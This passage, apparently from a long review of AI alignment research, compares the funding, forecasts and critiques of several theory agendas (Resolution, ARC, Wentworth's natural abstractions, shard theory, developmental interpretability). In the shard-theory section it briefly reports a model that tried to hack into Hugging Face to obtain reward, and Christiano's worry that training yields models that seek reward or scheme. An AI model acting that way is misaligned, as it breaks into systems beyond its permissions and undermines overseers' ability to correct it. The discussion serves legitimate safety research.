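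It will also be hard to tell whether the grant has failed, because Resolution aims either to make progress towards confidence in alignment or to find evidence that alignment is hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried a job advertisement for Resolution, mentions that the organisation wants to sustain a culture of celebrating negative results. That is a healthy attitude, and a well-supported negative result would be valuable. But the first proposal for developmental interpretability had no failure condition either. The conditions on the last $52 million concern hiring and computing, so Resolution could meet them without showing that any of its theories is correct.

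Resolution's reliance on a single funder is another weakness. Its founders chose not to join an AI company partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to receive a good deal of the wealth that Anthropic's planned share sale will create. Most of the money it has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Nothing suggests that the funder has tried to influence Resolution's conclusions, but the founders say they want to raise larger sums from a mix of sources later.

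### What Coefficient Giving was buying

Resolution lists five research areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and "personas", which are patterns in how models behave. Learning theory includes singular learning theory among several approaches, and game theory includes agent foundations. Heuristic arguments, including the estimation of low probabilities, are on the list although none of the founders came from ARC. The founders expect the list to change with the research directors they hire, and they don't know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

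A funder can support such a portfolio while expecting each part of it to fail. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%, or 34% without singular learning theory. On these invented numbers, Coefficient Giving could have been nearly as willing to fund the portfolio if it had thought singular learning theory worthless. The real approaches aren't independent, since they share staff and a reliance on automation, and the founders hope that partial successes will combine. Both facts make it harder to infer from the total funding what the funder thought of any one part.

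The funder was also paying for particular people. Irving helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, contributed to the theory of debate and led teams that built early language models at DeepMind. Resolution's research directors report to him. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus. Coefficient Giving had been funding their work since early 2025, so it must have had a reasonably high opinion of them. But it could have valued them as mathematicians and managers who would move to something else if singular learning theory stopped being useful. In 2024, Adam Gleave had expected Timaeus to do that.

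The $1.557 million grant from January 2025 is a better guide to Open Philanthropy's opinion of developmental interpretability itself than the $160 million, because it went only to Timaeus and was for work on singular learning theory. It shows that the funder thought the approach worth supporting for a while, with about a hundredth as much money.

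## How proponents rated their own work, and where outside judges disagreed

Funders and critics have rarely given a numerical probability that one of these agendas would succeed. Some of the researchers gave probabilities, but for different outcomes. Paul Christiano estimated the chance that ARC would reach its goals, John Wentworth estimated the chance that his whole strategy would work in time, and Alex Turner estimated the chance that AI systems would want reward.

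### ARC's odds

In 2025 David Matolcsi wrote that, as he understood it, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was about 0%. The next year Christiano put the chance at about 10%. He wrote that to succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. It would have to do all this before AI systems made its researchers obsolete.

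Christiano considers one of ARC's two main assumptions, the no-coincidence principle, very likely. He gives less than even odds to the other, that explanations aren't much harder to find than the phenomena. If the chances were, for illustration, 90% and 45%, both assumptions would hold about 40% of the time. An overall chance of 10% would then mean that ARC has only a one in four chance of finishing even if both are right. The shortage of time and the problem of real data presumably account for most of the drop from 40% to 10%.

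Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If nearly all of the benefit comes from the 10% chance of success, ARC's success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, beyond what others would have achieved without it. He thinks very few other ways to reduce the risk compete with this. If fifty projects each removed 2% of whatever risk the others left, a risk of 20% would fall to about 7%.

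Matolcsi's figure of about 0% is his own view, which he didn't adjust towards that of colleagues he respected. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but he thought that if he raised the number out of modesty, the stakes were high enough that he would have to keep working at ARC. By Christiano's arithmetic, even a 1% chance of success would reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 0.04 percentage points, or about three million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill all eight billion people. Matolcsi refused to let a small probability that he didn't believe in decide his career. Because his figure is unadjusted, the gap between 0% and 10% probably overstates how much the two men disagree.

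He also thought that ARC's researchers would do something else if they were as pessimistic as he was. If so, the staff's average estimate of the plan's chances will stay fairly high whether or not the plan is good, because people who lose faith in it leave.

Matolcsi and Christiano agree on more than one would expect from the numbers. Matolcsi saw a decent chance that ARC would stumble on a useful empirical technique along the way, and Christiano also counts smaller benefits of this kind. Replying to Matolcsi, Jacob Hilton said that some of the objections amounted to calling the project incredibly daunting and ambitious. He basically agreed, but still thought it a promising target.

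Christiano added that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is unusually short for a theoretical agenda. But he didn't name a result that would make ARC stop, and a "significant" probability still allows that a failure could take much longer to discover.

### Whether the field undervalues ARC's work

Christiano argues for more work like ARC's because he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks most alignment research tries to shape how models generalise, stop them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. Methods for shaping generalisation could all fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training will reward, however developers set it up. Methods for stopping harm could fail together once people can't recognise a malicious action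 even when someone points it out. Detecting misalignment wouldn't provide a way to fix it. He considers ARC the most promising single backup plan.

He now thinks that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, and that he gave it too little attention in his influential 2016 essay on aligning AI built from existing techniques. He wants only a little effort to go to fundamentally new methods and isn't asking most researchers to join in.

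Shallow Review estimates that at most ten people work on ARC's problem. That small number doesn't show that the field undervalues the work, because if Matolcsi is right, even ten may be too many. Open Philanthropy was also interested in estimating rare failures, so at least one large funder valued part of the agenda.

Shallow Review gives no odds. Its compilers warn that they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. According to the entry on heuristic explanations, success should allow alignment methods that people can read, but ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations. The catalogue is more useful for finding who works on an agenda than for judging it.

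### Wentworth's yearly forecasts

Wentworth has published a version of his plan around the end of every year since 2021, so his forecasts are the easiest to check. In *The Plan* he gave himself a better than even chance of working out how to align AI in time. His median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in all areas, was 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to agree on its basic questions and tools within about five years. He also hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks. He didn't expect this approach to look plausible to other people yet.

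He wrote in *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) that the algorithms "basically didn't happen", but that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice only slightly slower. He said this combination can be a sign that theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about. He also revealed a more optimistic private estimate, extrapolated from his rate of progress in 2021, that the plan would take eight years, with about three for the main concepts and five for putting them into practice. He thought he was on schedule.

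His greatest source of hope that year was other alignment researchers. He gave a 40% chance that they would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years. A reader who selected the post for LessWrong's front page called it one of the most hopeful things they had read recently, mainly because of this convergence, but added that they weren't an alignment researcher.

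By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up on the field converging. That doesn't make his 40% forecast a bad one, but much of his optimism had depended on convergence, and he now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". This isn't quite comparable with his 2021 estimate, which was of the chance that his own plan would work. He and David Lorell thought they would need to be three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

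They had also spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a pretty major mistake. One reader reminded Wentworth of his own warning about theory and practice. He answered that practice had been about as hard as he expected, and that he worried more about the opposite error of learning things about today's networks that won't matter for future ones.

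*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no odds. Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a major foothold on the problem and say they don't yet know what the next one will look like. They still need to explain, among other things, how a mind represents its abstractions and how to derive high-level laws, such as the gas laws, from low-level physics. Wentworth's private schedule called for the main concepts to be ready by about the end of 2024. He had expected theory and practice to overlap, so the length of the delay can't be stated exactly, but the conceptual part has clearly taken longer than he guessed.

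Wentworth may also have less time than he assumed. In 2024 he thought that if the excitement about the newest reasoning models was overblown, AGI was probably about ten years away and a slump in AI was likely within a year or so. He thought it less likely that the excitement was justified, but in that case AI systems might be improving themselves in two or three years, and he would have to hand much of the alignment research to them. Resolution's founders reported in 2026 that coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, which is some evidence for the shorter forecast.

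Two readers of the 2025 update thought Wentworth and Lorell had made much less progress than the pair believed. The first compared the work with what the pair had said they needed, and suspected that they were looking for a general theory after studying too few examples. The second compared it with everything people have ever learned about concepts, and guessed that 10,000 people, or perhaps 1,000, had contributed at least as much. The first strongly disagreed if that meant 10,000 contributions at Wentworth's level. Both readers, like several of the funders, admired Wentworth more than the theory. The first ranked his writing on the philosophy of alignment third, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, and the second thought he was very likely among the ten people who had shown the best understanding of alignment.

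Wentworth and Lorell write that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions lists other mathematical work, including Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and a paper on levels of abstraction by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. How quickly the agenda has advanced therefore depends partly on whether one counts work by people who don't follow Wentworth's approach.

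### Revised claims about shard theory and developmental interpretability

Turner and Quintin Pope haven't given odds that shard theory will solve alignment. Turner's 2–5% estimate from 2022 was the chance that AI systems would make decisions mainly based on reward, an outcome he now considers more likely. Such a forecast could prove right even if nobody ever learns to choose a system's values.

Christiano is more worried. He isn't sure that more training of the current kind would make models seek reward robustly, but he thinks it quite possible that developers will end up with models that either seek reward or scheme. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made it look more likely that punishing bad behaviour only teaches models to avoid being penalised. He describes a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. He thinks the only important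 difference between that behaviour and an attempt to take over a government is how capable the model is. Turner would probably ask whether the model wanted the reward itself or was only trying to pass a test, but if Christiano is right, that distinction matters less for safety than for the theory.

The people behind developmental interpretability have become more modest since they made a two-year forecast in 2023. In 2026, Resolution's founders wrote that all of their bets could fail. They also wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies build the most advanced models, and that doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult. They had a reason to stress this, because they were arguing that a large new organisation might do what small ones can't, but the statement also covers Timaeus's own record.

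Outsiders have sometimes claimed more for Timaeus than its founders did. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, credited it with influencing research at leading AI companies. His claim and the founders' more modest one can both be true, since researchers at a company may take up an idea long before it changes how the company trains its models.

Wentworth, a rival theorist, thinks singular learning theory or something like it is probably a necessary foundation for understanding what networks learn, but that it doesn't explain how they represent the structure of the world. A reader of his 2025 update thought even this was too generous, because the theory's Bayesian learner isn't limited to nearby settings of the weights, as real training is. The reader argued that a local search will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts if none of them helps until all are in place, but if the parts come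 in useful groups of at most 50, the search takes only as long as finding the largest group. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of learning to differ, though the reader hadn't worked it out mathematically.

### Kinds of disagreement

A critic can think a theory is true but too hard to develop, or that it is well developed but useless for alignment. Each cell in the table gives a proponent's position first, then an outside judge's.

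| Question | Natural abstractions | Shard theory | Developmental interpretability | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the main claim true? | Wentworth: many minds share concepts. Soares: which ones a mind uses probably depends on its design | Turner: trained agents usually won't want reward above all. Chan: "agents maximise reward" is a decent approximation | Hoogland and colleagues, 2023: sudden transitions dominate training. Ji and colleagues: one skill formed gradually in a larger model | Christiano: everything computational very likely has an explanation. Matolcsi: dubious |
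| Is it tractable? | Wentworth: better than even in 2021. Open Philanthropy: progress on agency has been extremely difficult | Turner: many reasonable curricula might work. Steiner: nobody knows how to choose one | Resolution: any of its bets could fail. Outside odds: none found | Christiano: about 10%. Matolcsi: about 0% |
| How much have researchers done? | Wentworth: far more than he expected in 2020. Two readers: little | Proponents: none found. One commentator: a language for a future theory | Timaeus: enough to show the agenda is viable. Richardson: its key insight seems valid | Winer: very early. Matolcsi: close to nothing on the hardest parts |
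| Would success help alignment? | Wentworth: most plans need it. Jenner: plausibly, but other routes may be better | Turner: an AI that keeps some care for people would do. Soares: that is an easier problem | Resolution: it could show when to intervene, not what to aim for. Open Philanthropy: it could have valuable uses | Christiano: it would be transformative. Matolcsi: both planned uses have serious gaps |
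| How much rigour does it need? | Wentworth: formality can come too early. Jenner: more would speed him up | Turner: it needs a mathematical theory of how values combine. Chan: it lacks a definition of a shard | Resolution: proofs are worth far more than experiments. Open Philanthropy: experiments usually suit today's models better | Hilton: explanations should be mathematical. Outside view: none found |

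The two sides are often closest on how much researchers have done, particularly for developmental interpretability and heuristic explanations.

Wentworth's claim that success would help alignment has drawn the most varied objections. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he calls abstraction a "robust bottleneck", a problem that blocks many different plans. His preferred plan is still to point an AI's internal search at a suitable concept. One reader thought that concepts such as love and humour might come naturally to people but not to an AI with a different kind of mind. Another had worried in 2022 that an AI could have the ordinary concept of a tree but disagree with people about borderline cases such as palms, and that most of the danger might lie in disagreements like that. Wentworth answered that concepts are clusters, which don't need exact boundaries, but the reader still didn't see why the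 boundaries wouldn't matter.

A third reader doubted that anyone could redirect a mind this way even after finding the right concept, because values are spread throughout it. The reader imagined editing a person stranded on an island so that they would spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. Eventually the person would ask why they were doing it, and an edit that stopped them from asking might also stop them from thinking well enough to solve the problem. Someone replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan must be partly separate from the goals. The reader accepted this for periods of about ten minutes and, after a few hours' thought, became slightly more optimistic about longer ones. Wentworth could complete his theory of abstraction without settling this dispute.

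Wentworth also thinks many interpretability researchers are wrong to focus on language models, because text is already a high-level description of the world, whereas images are closer to the physical things he cares about. One researcher replied that the field is still asking basic questions, such as when networks organise themselves into separate parts, and that the answers are probably much the same for text and images. Wentworth regards the focus on such questions as the problem. He thinks that researchers need to learn how a network's internal parts correspond to things in the world, and that images would make this easier.

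The theorists disagree about rigour with one another as well as with outsiders. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research looks promising, and that even an informal proof is worth hundreds. Wentworth is more relaxed about formal proof, partly because the founders need strict filters for automated research, while he and Lorell have mostly been checking their own work.
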